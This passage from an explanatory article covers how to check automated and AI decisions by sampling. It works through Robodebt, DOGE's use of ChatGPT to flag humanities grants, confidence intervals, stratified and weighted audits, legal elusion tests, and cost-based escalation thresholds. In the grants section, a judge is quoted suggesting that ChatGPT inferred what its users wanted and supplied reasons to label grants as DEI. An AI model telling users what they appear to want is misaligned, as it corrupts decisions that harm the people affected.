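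The department could have answered Glenn's question by checking a random sample of a few hundred debts against real wages. It could have afforded to request employers' records for 300 cases, though not for 783,000. Some employers had closed, as Mr S found, and the department would have had to count those debts as unverified instead of dropping them from the sample.

Reviewing a sample could not have made the scheme lawful. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging did not comply with social security law, and the government later cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on it. Even if a sample had found 95% of the amounts correct, the department would still have lacked the authority to calculate them that way, and the good result might have helped to keep the scheme going. Lawyers at Social Services, the separate department responsible for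 welfare policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with that law. The public inquiry found that the explanation the Ombudsman received falsely described this advice as concerning a different proposal, and the Commission later found that a Social Services official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. Individual appeals did not stop the scheme either. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that the scheme carried on despite numerous tribunal decisions rejecting averaging.

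Anyone who read Robodebt's rule could have predicted that it would fail for people with irregular work, but a language model has no such rule to read.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research and writing. Two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, had used ChatGPT to look for grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). They asked it "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and required an answer of under 120 characters that began with "Yes" or "No", according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026).

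Strictly speaking, people did read these decisions. The two men sorted the answers into spreadsheets, and according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*, the agency's chairperson signed the termination notices. How closely anyone read each answer is less clear, and there was little to read. SDNY Blog, which covers the federal court that heard the case, says the men gave ChatGPT only cursory descriptions of the grants. Someone who checked a "Yes" against the same short description would have had little chance of noticing a mistake.

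One of the projects labelled as DEI was an anthology of short fiction about the Holocaust by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union, according to PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*. In a passage of the ruling quoted by the Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, the judge wrote that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that the men wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them. If so, the errors would all be towards "Yes", and asking the same question about more grants would only have produced more of them.

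If someone had drawn 50 of the "Yes" answers at random and read the full applications, the grants listed near the anthology in the spreadsheet might have raised doubts before the notices went out. But the reviewer would first have needed a definition of "relate at all to DEI" precise enough to identify wrong answers. In May 2026 the judge ruled the terminations unlawful because DOGE had no authority over the grants and because the government had selected them by viewpoint. More accurate labels would not have changed either ground. She also rejected the argument that ChatGPT, rather than the government, was responsible for the classification.

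### Can cheap errors be left to complaints?

A manager at the retailer might accept all this and still object that a mistake about a refund does less harm than a false accusation of fraud. A customer who doesn't get her money back for a kettle can write again, an employee can fix the mistake in two minutes, and the reviewer's salary may cost more than the two errors that a daily sample finds.

For some decisions, complaints and confidence scores are enough. If software assigns the wrong flavour to a yoghurt in a search filter, the harm is slight and anyone who notices can report it. Reviewing such labels every day would be a waste, though the company would still want to know if the model suddenly got half of them wrong.

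However, a decision that is easy to reverse in principle may rarely be reversed. Australians could ask for a reassessment of a Robodebt bill at any time, even after paying it. Manthorpe reports that the department sent 114,653 letters telling people with earlier debts that they could ask for a review. Of them, 4,857 got in touch and 707, or about one in 160, asked for a review. The letters did not go to people whose recovery fee the department had already reassessed or waived, so these figures leave out some of the most persistent people. Even so, the department would have been wrong to take the silence of the rest as agreement that their debts were correct.

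Some errors also become permanent before anyone notices them. Strydom (2026), in *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision*, imagines an employee in New Zealand who calls a law firm 80 days after being dismissed. The firm's AI assistant rejects the case as "not a fit", and no lawyer hears about it. The employee has 90 days to raise a grievance with the employer, so ten days later they may have lost the whole claim because of a mistake that one phone call could have corrected. Strydom recommends that audits focus more on rejections, since a lawyer will see the enquiries that the assistant accepts and can still catch a mistake.

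The retailer can test whether complaints are a good enough guide to how many refunds it wrongly refuses. For a few weeks, it would review a random sample of refusals, wait to correct any errors, and see which of the wrongly refused customers complain on their own. It would then refund the others. If a quarter of the wrongly refused customers complain, 30 valid complaints a day suggest about 120 false refusals, and the retailer could rely on the complaint count for a while. It would have to repeat the test after changing the refusal letter or the complaint form, since either change could affect how many people complain. It would still need to sample approvals separately to find the false ones.

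## How many decisions should be reviewed, and how should they be chosen?

Suppose the retailer's reviewer spends two days checking 200 of one day's 10,000 refund decisions. A program chooses the sample by giving every entry in the log a random number and selecting the 200 entries with the lowest numbers. The reviewer finds four wrong decisions, so the estimated error rate is 4 ÷ 200, or 2%. The true rate is also 2% in this example, but another random sample of 200 could easily have contained two errors or six.

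### What 200 reviews can establish

A confidence interval is a range, calculated from a sample, that allows for chance differences between samples. If the retailer drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true error rate. For four errors in a sample of 200, the interval runs from about 0.8% to 5.0%. The day's 10,000 decisions could therefore include about 80 to 500 errors.

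The best-known formula for a 95% confidence interval takes the estimate and adds or subtracts 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the truth. For a simple random sample, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the error rate and n is the number of reviews. With p = 2% and n = 200, it is 0.99 percentage points. The formula works badly when errors are few. For example, two errors in 100 reviews give an interval from −0.7% to 4.7%, even though an error rate can't be negative.

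NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the American standards agency's statistics handbook, presents the Wilson interval as a better method. Its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%

The lower limit of a Wilson interval can't fall below zero, and the method works for almost any combination of error rate and sample size. For two errors in 100, it gives about 0.6% to 7.0%. The range of 0.8% to 5.0% above was calculated the same way.

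What if the reviewer checks 300 decisions and finds nothing wrong? The estimate is 0%, but the model may still make mistakes. If its error rate were p, the chance of drawing 300 correct decisions in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At an error rate of 2% that chance is only 0.2%, so 2% is hard to believe. At 1% it is 4.9%, which is just about believable. The usual cut-off is the rate at which a clean sample has a 5% chance:

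(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, means that after n reviews without an error, the retailer can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 3/n. After 300 such reviews, the upper limit is 1%, or 100 errors a day.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. Eypasch and colleagues applied it to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the results were still compatible with such an injury in 4 of every 1,000 operations, or in 12 of every 100.

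All these calculations assume that the cases were drawn at random. Choi and colleagues, whose calibration tests appeared earlier, work out how little we can learn from the checked cases if they weren't. If someone picked the 200 refund decisions by hand and found four errors, the other 9,800 could all be right or all be wrong, so the error rate of all 10,000 could be anywhere between 0.04% and 98.04%. The calculations also assume that the reviewer's own answers are correct.

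### Why "review 10%" is not a standard

Precision depends mainly on how many cases people check, and hardly at all on what share of the total they check, although company policies often set the amount of review as a percentage. The exact standard error for a simple random sample corrects for this share with a factor of √(1 − n/N), where n is the number of cases checked and N is the total number of decisions. For 200 reviews out of 10,000, the factor is 0.99. It matters only when people check a large share of the decisions.

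The table compares three companies whose models all have an error rate of 2%:

| Decisions a day | Reviews at 10% | Standard error at 10% | Standard error with 200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 1.88 points | 0.77 points |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.42 points | 0.98 points |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.04 points | 0.99 points |

Under a 10% rule, the smallest company's sample would contain one error on average, which is too few to learn much from. The largest company would have to employ 1,000 reviewers and would then know its error rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, which is probably more precision than anyone needs. With 200 reviews each, the two larger companies get almost the same precision as each other.

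Halving the standard error takes four times as many reviews. To estimate an error rate of around 2% to within one point either way, with 95% confidence, the retailer needs about 750 reviews. Estimating it to within half a point takes about 3,000, or 30 working days for one reviewer. The retailer should therefore choose the number of reviews based on the decision that depends on the result. Two hundred reviews are plenty to confirm that fewer than one refund decision in ten is wrong, but far too few to choose between two suppliers whose models are wrong 2% and 2.5% of the time.

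A fixed margin such as "within one percentage point" can also mislead when errors are rare. It is half of an error rate of 2%, but ten times an error rate of 0.1%. McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, compare four common intervals and argue that the margin should be set relative to the size of the rate. For a 2% rate, a margin of one tenth of the rate is 0.2 points, and achieving it would take nearly 19,000 reviews if the retailer drew them from several weeks of decisions.

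### Sampling the confidence groups separately

The retailer has a confidence score for every decision, and it can use the scores to get more out of the same 200 reviews. Instead of drawing from the whole log, it draws one random sample from the 9,000 high-confidence decisions and another from the 1,000 low-confidence ones. Each group is a stratum. The overall estimate is the sum of each stratum's share of all decisions times the error rate in its sample:

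estimated error rate = 0.9 × (error rate in the high-confidence sample) + 0.1 × (error rate in the low-confidence sample)

Suppose the reviewer checks 148 high-confidence decisions and finds two errors (1.35%), and checks 52 low-confidence decisions and finds five (9.6%). The estimated error rate for the day is 0.9 × 1.35% + 0.1 × 9.6%, or about 2.2%. Dividing the seven errors by the 200 reviews would give 3.5%, which is too high because low-confidence decisions make up 26% of the sample but only 10% of the day's decisions.

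How the retailer divides the reviews affects the precision:

| Method | High-confidence reviews | Low-confidence reviews | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 180 | about 20 | 0.99 points |
| In proportion to size | 180 | 20 | 0.97 points |
| Equal split | 100 | 100 | 0.95 points |
| Best split | 148 | 52 | 0.85 points |

The standard errors use the true error rates, 1% for high-confidence decisions and 11% for low-confidence ones. With n₁ high-confidence and n₂ low-confidence reviews, the standard error is √(0.9² × 0.01 × 0.99/n₁ + 0.1² × 0.11 × 0.89/n₂).

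A stratum should get more reviews if it is large, because a mistake about its error rate then has a big effect on the total. It should also get more if it is hard to predict whether its decisions are right. When 99% of decisions are right, one more review usually confirms what was expected, but the result is less predictable in a group with 11% errors. This uncertainty is measured by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the error rate, and it is 0.10 for the high-confidence group and 0.31 for the low-confidence one. Multiplying by each group's share of decisions gives 0.090 and 0.031, and dividing 200 reviews in that ratio gives 148 and 52. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation.

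Three quarters of the reviews go to the high-confidence group, where errors are rare, because that group adds more uncertainty to the estimate of the overall error rate. Under the equal split, it accounts for 89% of the variance (the square of the standard error), even though it gets half of the reviews. The reviewer will find only one or two errors in the 148 high-confidence cases and about six in the 52 others, so a manager who wants to correct as many decisions as possible would assign all the reviews to the low-confidence group.

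The gain here is modest, since a simple random sample would need about 268 reviews to match the best split of 200. How many reviews a company saves depends on how well its scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, measured this for models that classify images. They grouped the images by how likely the model was to be right, as predicted before anyone checked the answers. In their three main examples, stratified sampling with one model needed about a tenth as many checked images as simple random sampling on a set of everyday objects and animals, about a fifth as many on photographs of cars, and no fewer on scenes from a computer game.

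Fogliato and colleagues also tested the difference estimator, which uses the scores without requiring strata. Suppose the scores of all 10,000 refund decisions imply an average error rate of 3%. The reviewer checks a simple random sample of 200, for which the scores imply 3.2%, and finds that 2% are wrong. The scores overestimated the sample's error rate by 1.2 points, so the retailer subtracts 1.2 from 3 and gets an estimate of 1.8%. They found that this method could greatly improve estimates from a simple random sample. It made little difference when added to stratified sampling, because the strata had already used the same information.

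### Oversampling risky cases without biasing the result

Companies often want to review a larger share of some cases for reasons other than precision, such as the money at stake. They can still get a fair overall estimate if they know every decision's inclusion probability, which is its chance of being sampled.

For example, say 500 of the day's 10,000 refund requests are for expensive goods, and the model gets 50 of them wrong. It gets 150 of the other 9,500 wrong, so the total is still 200 errors. The retailer draws 100 of the expensive requests (a chance of one in 5) and 190 of the ordinary ones (a chance of one in 50). An average draw looks like this:

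| Requests | Reviewed | Errors found | Each error represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 100 of 500 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Ordinary | 190 of 9,500 | 3 | 50 | 150 |
| All | 290 of 10,000 | 13 | | 200 |

A manager who divides 13 by 290 will report an error rate of 4.5%, more than double the true figure. The correct method is to count each error as one divided by its inclusion probability, which gives 200 errors, or 2%. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and the stratified formula above is a special case of it. It also works when each request has its own probability of review, such as one that rises with the price.

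The program therefore has to log the probabilities when it draws the sample, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them a year later. No probability may be zero. If the retailer never samples refunds under a certain price, it can't use reweighting to estimate how many of those refunds are wrong.

Reweighting removes the bias from oversampling, but the estimate can still be less precise. In this example, one more error among the ordinary requests would raise the estimate by half a point. The standard error is 0.87 points, slightly worse than the 0.82 points of a simple random sample of 290. However, the retailer gets 100 reviews of expensive requests, while a simple random sample would contain about 15. Oversampling is therefore worthwhile if the retailer mainly worries about expensive mistakes.

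### A simulated audit of exam answers

Choi and colleagues tested how well these methods work with a language model's own confidence scores. They used answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to the exam questions in MMLU-Pro, for which the right answers are known. They sorted the answers into up to five groups by stated confidence, merging any group with fewer than 25 answers into its neighbour. Then they drew a random sample from each group, pretended that people had checked only those answers, and used them to estimate the model's accuracy. They compared each estimate with the true figure of 80.54%, repeating the process 5,000 times for each method and each of five sample sizes.

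The estimates were very close to the truth on average, even though the models' confidence scores were often badly calibrated. Poor calibration does no harm here because the estimate relies on random sampling within the groups.

With 200 checked answers, the typical error of the estimate (the root mean square error) depended heavily on the division:

| Division of the 200 checks | Typical error |
|---|---|
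| Equal numbers from each group | 4.56 points |
| In proportion to size | 2.46 points |
| Best possible division | 2.41 points |

The equal split did badly because GPT-5.5's scores put most of the answers in one or two groups. If one of five groups holds 90% of the answers, an equal split uses only 40 of the 200 checks on that group. By the standard formula, a simple random sample of 200 answers would have had a standard error of about 2.8 points, so stratifying with an equal split was clearly worse than not stratifying. For the retailer, the equal split is slightly better than a simple random sample, but the retailer has only two groups, and one is much harder to predict than the other.

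Dividing the sample among groups in proportion to their size is the safer default. It requires no guess about the groups' error rates, and Choi and colleagues show that it gives the strongest guarantee that holds whatever those rates are. The best possible division requires knowing the rates in advance, and an audit would be unnecessary if they were already known. In the simulation, knowing them improved the result by only 0.05 points.

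A company that expects a larger gain can run a small pilot first. Choi and colleagues check ten cases from each group, estimate how hard each group is to predict, and divide the remaining checks accordingly. They add half a correct and half an incorrect answer to each group's pilot results, so that a group with ten correct answers out of ten isn't estimated to be error-free. Suppose the retailer's pilot finds no errors among ten high-confidence decisions and one among ten low-confidence decisions. The retailer would then review 162 high-confidence and 38 low-confidence decisions in total. The ideal division is 148 and 52, but the standard error would be only slightly higher, at about 0.87 points instead of 0.85, so the division doesn't have to be exact.

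Averaging all of a group's reviews from both stages can bias the estimate, because the pilot results determine how many more cases each group gets. Choi and colleagues instead treat the pilot cases as known and use the later sample only to estimate the cases that the pilot left out.

These results come from multiple-choice questions with an answer key, and the model got about a fifth of them wrong. At an error rate of 2%, a sample of 200 would contain only about four errors, so the uncertainty would be much larger relative to the estimated error rate.

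### Rare but serious errors

A customer asks for a refund on a kettle after 40 days and mentions that it gave her an electric shock. The model refuses because the 30-day limit has passed. This is correct under the refund rule but a serious mistake under the safety policy, which requires somebody to look into dangerous products. If one of these errors occurs among 10,000 decisions each day, a random sample of 200 from that day has a 2% chance of including it. By the rule of three, a reviewer would have to check 30,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no such errors to be 95% confident that they affect at most one decision in 10,000. At 100 reviews a day, that would take one reviewer 300 working days.

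Targeted searches are better suited to finding rare failures than random sampling. Software can search all 10,000 messages for words such as "shock", "smoke" and "burn", and a person can read every message it finds. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide for engineers who build products on language models, recommends targeted searches for rare failures. It suggests looking for signals that tend to accompany the failure, such as a known pattern in the input, repeated attempts or an unusually long exchange. If the search finds 40 messages a day and a person reads them all, each has an inclusion probability of one, so the retailer can count each error among them once and add the total to the number of errors estimated from a random sample of the other messages.

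Every targeted method misses some problems, though. According to the guide, a model trained to flag likely failures tends to find the kinds of problems it was trained to detect. A search for "shock" won't find a customer's complaint that the kettle "bit me when I touched the handle". The guide therefore advises keeping some random cases in every batch, although a small batch can also miss rare problems.

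hamel.dev recommends looking at 100 or more fresh cases in each review cycle, typically every two to four weeks. That is a small number for estimating an error rate, but the guide's main aim is to discover what kinds of failure exist. For that purpose it is more reasonable. The rule of three also works in reverse: a random sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example of any failure that affects 3% of cases. For a failure that affects 0.4% of cases, the chance is about one in three.

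### Small groups of customers

Say 200 of the retailer's daily requests are in Polish, and the model gets 20 of them wrong. That's an error rate of 10%, five times the average. A simple random sample of 200 will contain about four Polish requests, and there is a two-in-three chance that the model got all four right. Reviewers can therefore estimate the overall error rate accurately at 2% and still miss the problem with Polish requests.

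Because precision depends on the number of reviews, a small group needs about as many reviews as a large one for an equally precise estimate of its error rate. The retailer could make Polish requests a separate stratum and check 50 a day for four days. With 200 reviews and an error rate of 10%, the standard error is about 2.1 percentage points, which is precise enough to show that the model does much worse in Polish than on average. When calculating the overall error rate, the retailer then has to weight these requests at 2%, their share of all requests.

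Separate random samples of a few hundred decisions each in Maltese and Slovenian would also directly measure how often Meta's software makes mistakes in those languages, regardless of how often users complain. The overturn rates described in the first section leave that question open.

The reviewing work grows with the number of groups. Reviewing 200 decisions in each of twenty languages means 4,000 reviews, or 40 working days. Looking at many groups also makes false alarms more likely, since on average one in twenty 95% intervals will miss the true rate. The language with the worst result may have had an unrepresentative sample by chance, so the retailer should check a second sample before concluding that the model is bad at that language.

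### Errors that cluster in one place

Clustered errors matter most when the sample is clustered too. Suppose the 10,000 requests come from 250 equally busy shops with 40 requests each, and one shop has the faulty till from the previous section, which makes the model wrongly refuse all 40 of its customers. A reviewer might pick five shops at random and check all their requests, because receipts from the same shop look alike and are convenient to review together. That is also 200 reviews, and every decision has the same chance of selection. But 49 times out of 50, the sample will miss the faulty shop and the estimate will be about 1.6%. The other time, it will include the faulty shop and the estimate will be about 21%. The estimate is correct on average over many samples, but a single sample will almost never give the correct rate. The formulas for a simple random sample would also make the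 result look far more certain than it is.

The retailer can treat each shop as a stratum and draw one request at random from each every day. The 250 reviews are then certain to include a receipt from the faulty till, whereas a simple random sample of 250 would have a 63% chance of including one. After three days, the reviewer would have found three errors at the same shop, which is unlikely to be chance. Because the same share of each shop's requests is reviewed, the estimate needs no reweighting. Stratifying only works if the errors follow a division that somebody thought of. If the cause were a type of receipt paper used in many shops, sampling by shop would not help much.

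### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers have used random samples for years to check decisions that would otherwise go unread. In an American lawsuit, each side has to hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests, and a large company may have millions to search. Software scores the documents for relevance, lawyers read those with high scores, and nobody reads the rest. A relevant document with a low score stays hidden, and the other side can't complain because it doesn't know the document exists.

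The documents that a search or review discards are called the null set. In an elusion test, people read a random sample of the null set, and the share that is relevant is the elusion rate. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*, the plaintiffs proposed such a sample. The defendants offered instead to discuss more search terms if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that a category of documents was missing. That approach relies on complaints from people who haven't seen what the search left out.

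*Pretrial Order No. 12* (2019), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida in lawsuits over 3M's earplugs, shows the steps. The two sides first reviewed a random sample of 1,750 documents to agree on what counted as relevant. The software learned from these and gave each document a score from 0 to 100, which it updated as 3M's reviewers read more. 3M could propose to stop training the software when it believed that more training would bring little benefit. The cutoff was then the lowest score of any document that a reviewer had marked as relevant. For the elusion test, the order required a simple random sample of 1,750 unread documents from below the cutoff. 3M's reviewers would read them first, and the plaintiffs' reviewers could then read the same documents without knowing how 3M had classified them.

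If none of the 1,750 documents had been relevant, the rule of three would have put the elusion rate at no more than about 0.17%. The order set no passing mark, but it required the parties to discuss a remedy if either the number or the nature of the missed documents showed that the software's criteria for relevance were too narrow. Like any sample, this one could not measure what lay outside the collection it was drawn from, which excluded spreadsheets, images, and audio and video files because the software needed text.

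The test did not settle the matter because the parties, even after several meetings, could not agree how many documents in the sample were relevant, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Pretrial Order No. 44* (2020). As a compromise, they named 28 that would count as relevant for training a new model. If 28 of 1,750 had been the agreed result, the elusion rate would have been 1.6%, with an interval from 1.1% to 2.3%. The discarded pile held at least 250,000 documents, so a rate of 1.6% would mean at least 4,000 relevant documents that nobody had read.

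The new model's training also included 900 random documents from the 250,000 that had scored just below the cutoff, 100 with a score of exactly 50, and 100 for each of five groups of search terms. These samples were deliberately drawn from places where relevant documents seemed likely, which suits training, but without weighting they would have been no use for estimating an overall rate.

An order in a price-fixing case against chicken producers measures the discarded pile against what the review found. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018) requires a stratified sample of 3,000 documents when a party uses such software: 500 from those that the review marked as relevant, 500 from those that human reviewers rejected, and 2,000 from those that the software excluded and nobody read. A lawyer who knows the case reads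 all 3,000 in one mixed pile, without being told where each came from. The parties then multiply each sample's share of relevant documents by the size of its pile. With invented pile sizes and results, the calculation looks like this:

| Pile | Documents | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as relevant | 100,000 | 450 of 500 | 90,000 |
| Rejected by people | 100,000 | 25 of 500 | 5,000 |
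| Excluded by software | 2,000,000 | 25 of 2,000 | 25,000 |

The elusion rate for the software's pile is only 1.25%, but the review has found just 90,000 of about 120,000 relevant documents, or 75%. This share is called recall. Under the order, a recall of around 70% to 80% is consistent with a good review but not decisive. The content of the missed documents also matters, because missing 25,000 near-copies of known emails is less serious than missing one new and important memo.

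The retailer can run the same test on the 9,000 high-confidence decisions that its software would handle alone if it escalated the rest. Their 1% error rate is equivalent to the elusion rate, and a sample of 1,750 would contain about 17 or 18 errors. The confidence score looks much less impressive when measured by recall, because only 110 of the day's 200 errors, or 55%, are in the low-confidence group.

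## How can low-confidence cases be passed to people?

If the retailer escalates its 1,000 low-confidence refund requests, ten reviewers will see 110 of the day's 200 errors before any refund or letter goes out. The retailer has to compare the cost of a review with the cost of a mistake to judge whether that is worth ten salaries, and whether escalating 500 or 2,000 requests would be better. Engineers worked out how to make this comparison in the 1950s, for machines that read printed characters.

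### The cost rule

Chow (1957) studied machines that recognised characters distorted by worn print or electrical noise. Such a machine could name the character or reject it. Chow gave a weight to each outcome (an error, a rejection, a correct reading) and derived the rule with the lowest expected loss. Griffin, King and Tunis describe an experimental machine of this kind for the banking industry's magnetic-ink characters in *A pattern identification system using linear decision functions*.

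In a second paper (1970, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977), Chow states the rule as rejecting a character when the probability of its most likely reading falls below a threshold. Rejected characters went to "rescan or manual inspection". Chow adds that engineers designing an optical page reader had found curves of errors against rejections useful.

For refunds, let p be the chance that the model's answer is wrong, L the cost of a wrong decision and r the cost of a review. If the software acts alone, it loses p × L on average. A review by someone who is always right costs r. The retailer should therefore escalate a request when

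p × L > r, or p > r/L

If a wrong decision costs 50 and a review costs 2, r/L is 4%, so the retailer escalates every request with a confidence score below 96%, provided the scores are accurate.

The scores don't have to be accurate everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold a case is on. If the model gives a request 97% and the true figure is 99%, the software acts alone either way. If the true figure is 95%, an error of the same size matters because the request should have gone to a person.

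Review costs can also differ between requests, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule with a separate review cost for each case. A review that requires calling a shop about a receipt might cost 10 instead of 2, which lowers the threshold for that request to 80%. The loss also varies, so for a phone that costs 500, a review costing 2 is worthwhile whenever the model's confidence is below 99.6%.

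### Coverage against errors

The first section gave error rates for only two groups of decisions. To compare several thresholds, suppose that the retailer ranks the day's 10,000 requests by score, that the errors are distributed as in the table below, and that reviewers make no mistakes. The last column adds 2 for each review and 50 for each remaining error.

| Lowest-scoring requests escalated | Coverage | Reviewers | Errors left | Error rate of automatic decisions | Daily cost |
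|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 200 | 2.0% | 10,000 |
| 500 | 95% | 5 | 125 | 1.3% | 7,250 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 10 | 90 | 1.0% | 6,500 |
| 2,000 | 80% | 20 | 65 | 0.8% | 7,250 |
| 5,000 | 50% | 50 | 30 | 0.6% | 11,500 |

The first five reviewers prevent 75 errors a day, the next five prevent 35, and the ten after that prevent only 25. The gains shrink because, as Chow noted in 1970, rejecting more cases also rejects many that the machine would have got right. Even among the 500 most doubtful requests, the model gets 425 right.

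Escalating 1,000 requests is cheapest because, under the cost rule, review saves money only where the model's error rate is above 4%. The rate is 7% for the 500 requests just below the confidence cutoff and 2.5% for the 1,000 just above it. The manager has to look at requests near the cutoff because the average error rate of all escalated requests can stay high even when the retailer escalates far too many. That average is 11% when 1,000 requests are escalated. It would still be 6.75% at 2,000, although reviewing half of those requests would cost more than it saved.

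Buyers can use the same kind of curve to compare suppliers. In a test of digit-reading systems, NIST had each system attach a confidence number to every digit. It then rejected the least confident answers first and plotted the error rate against the share rejected. A system with a slightly worse overall error rate can be the better choice if its error rate falls quickly as people take over the doubtful cases.

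### Reviewers who make mistakes

Now suppose that a reviewer corrects only 80% of the model's errors and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct answers. (How reliable real reviewers are is a separate matter; these figures are invented.) If they correct a share d of the errors and spoil a share f of the right answers, a review is worthwhile when

p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × L > r, or p > (r/L + f) ÷ (d + f)

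With the retailer's costs, this is (0.04 + 0.02) ÷ 0.82, or 7.3%. The threshold falls from 96% to about 93%.

This small change in the threshold halves the number of requests worth escalating. The second batch of 500, with its 7% error rate, is no longer quite worth reading. If the retailer escalates all 1,000 anyway, the reviewers correct 88 errors and create about 18 new ones, so the day ends with about 130 errors instead of 90. Hiring more people doesn't help much if they are no better at these cases than the model. The retailer should therefore measure d and f on its own escalated requests, which may be hard for people for the same reason they are hard for the model, such as a blurred photograph.

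### Separate thresholds for approvals and refusals

A false approval costs the retailer the price of the goods. A false refusal may cost more, since the customer may complain, get the money in the end, and still shop elsewhere. If the retailer puts the cost of a false approval at 50 and a false refusal at 100, the cost rule gives a threshold of 96% for approvals and 98% for refusals.

Separate thresholds can also help when the costs are equal but the scores are wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off if the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a threshold for each class. The retailer's model may be well calibrated when it approves but overconfident when it refuses, perhaps because it misreads dates more often than it misses cracks. A refusal scored 0.97 would then be more likely to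 be wrong than an approval with the same score.

However, few companies can say what a false refusal costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) sets limits on the reject rates instead. The retailer could likewise decide, based on its staffing, that reviewers can take 4% of approvals and 30% of refusals, then choose the two thresholds that produce those shares. The manager still makes a judgement about cost when choosing these percentages, but the workload is predictable.

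### Choosing a threshold from checked cases

The 96% threshold works only if the scores are accurate, and some scores in the earlier calibration check on damaged receipts were 10 points too high. Instead of assuming the scores are accurate, the retailer can take a random sample of requests, have people establish the right answers, and look for the lowest threshold above which the model makes few enough mistakes. Researchers call this approach selective prediction because the model answers only some of the cases.

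*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) turned passing on low-confidence cases into a method with a statistical guarantee. The paper covers LLM judges, language models that evaluate the output of other models. The judge picks the better of two texts, and its choice is correct if most human annotators prefer the same text. The same steps work for refunds.

Suppose the retailer wants to be 90% sure that at most 2% of its automatic decisions are wrong. Staff check 500 random requests. The retailer starts with a very high threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step, it counts the errors above the threshold and uses the binomial distribution to calculate a 90% upper limit for the true error rate. The rule of three gives a similar limit for samples without errors.

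| Requests above the threshold | Errors | Error rate in the sample | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 400 | 3 | 0.75% | 1.7% |
| 450 | 5 | 1.1% | 2.1% |

The third limit is above 2%, so the retailer goes back to the second threshold and lets the software decide roughly 80% of requests. The sample error rate at the third threshold was only 1.1%, but 450 cases are too few to rule out a true rate above 2%.

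This works even though the retailer tests several thresholds and keeps the lowest one that passes. The search moves down and stops at the first failure, so the retailer can end up with a threshold whose true error rate exceeds 2% only if it accepts the first such threshold it reaches. The upper limit keeps the chance of that at 10% or less.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on human ratings of summaries. They wanted the judge to agree with the human majority at least 90% of the time, used 500 labelled cases to set the thresholds, and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random divisions of the data:

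| How the judge decides which cases to answer | Coverage | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 answers if its own score is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, with the threshold that just reached 90% in the labelled cases | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| The guaranteed method | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Most engineers would probably use the method in the third row, but it fails about half the time. A threshold that only just passes on the labelled cases is about as likely to do slightly worse on new cases as slightly better. The guaranteed method allows for this variation and gives up little coverage here.

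The method tries up to three models before leaving a case to people. A small, cheap model judges first, a larger one takes the cases the first is unsure about, and GPT-4 takes those the second is also unsure about. GPT-4 handled 43.5% of the cases that the method decided. About 44% of all cases were still undecided at the end, and a company would need people to judge those. The models are now old, and a stronger judge might leave fewer cases undecided, but the guarantee would be calculated in the same way.

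### Choosing among many answers

A refund decision has two possible answers. If the retailer also wants a model to send each complaint to one of twenty departments, the score is spread over twenty options, and a fairly low score for the best option may no longer indicate doubt. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) with judges that choose the best of 5, 10 or 20 texts. With 20 texts, raising the threshold often did not increase the judge's agreement with people.

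Their method has two steps:

1. For each labelled case, the software finds how far down the model's ranking the right answer was. If it was among the top three in slightly more than 90% of cases, the software makes a shortlist of three for every new case. This is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that produce a set of answers containing the right one with a chosen probability.
2. The software measures how far the model's choice is ahead of the others on the shortlist. It sets a threshold for that lead with the same step-by-step test that Jung and colleagues use. If the lead is too small, a stronger model or a person decides.

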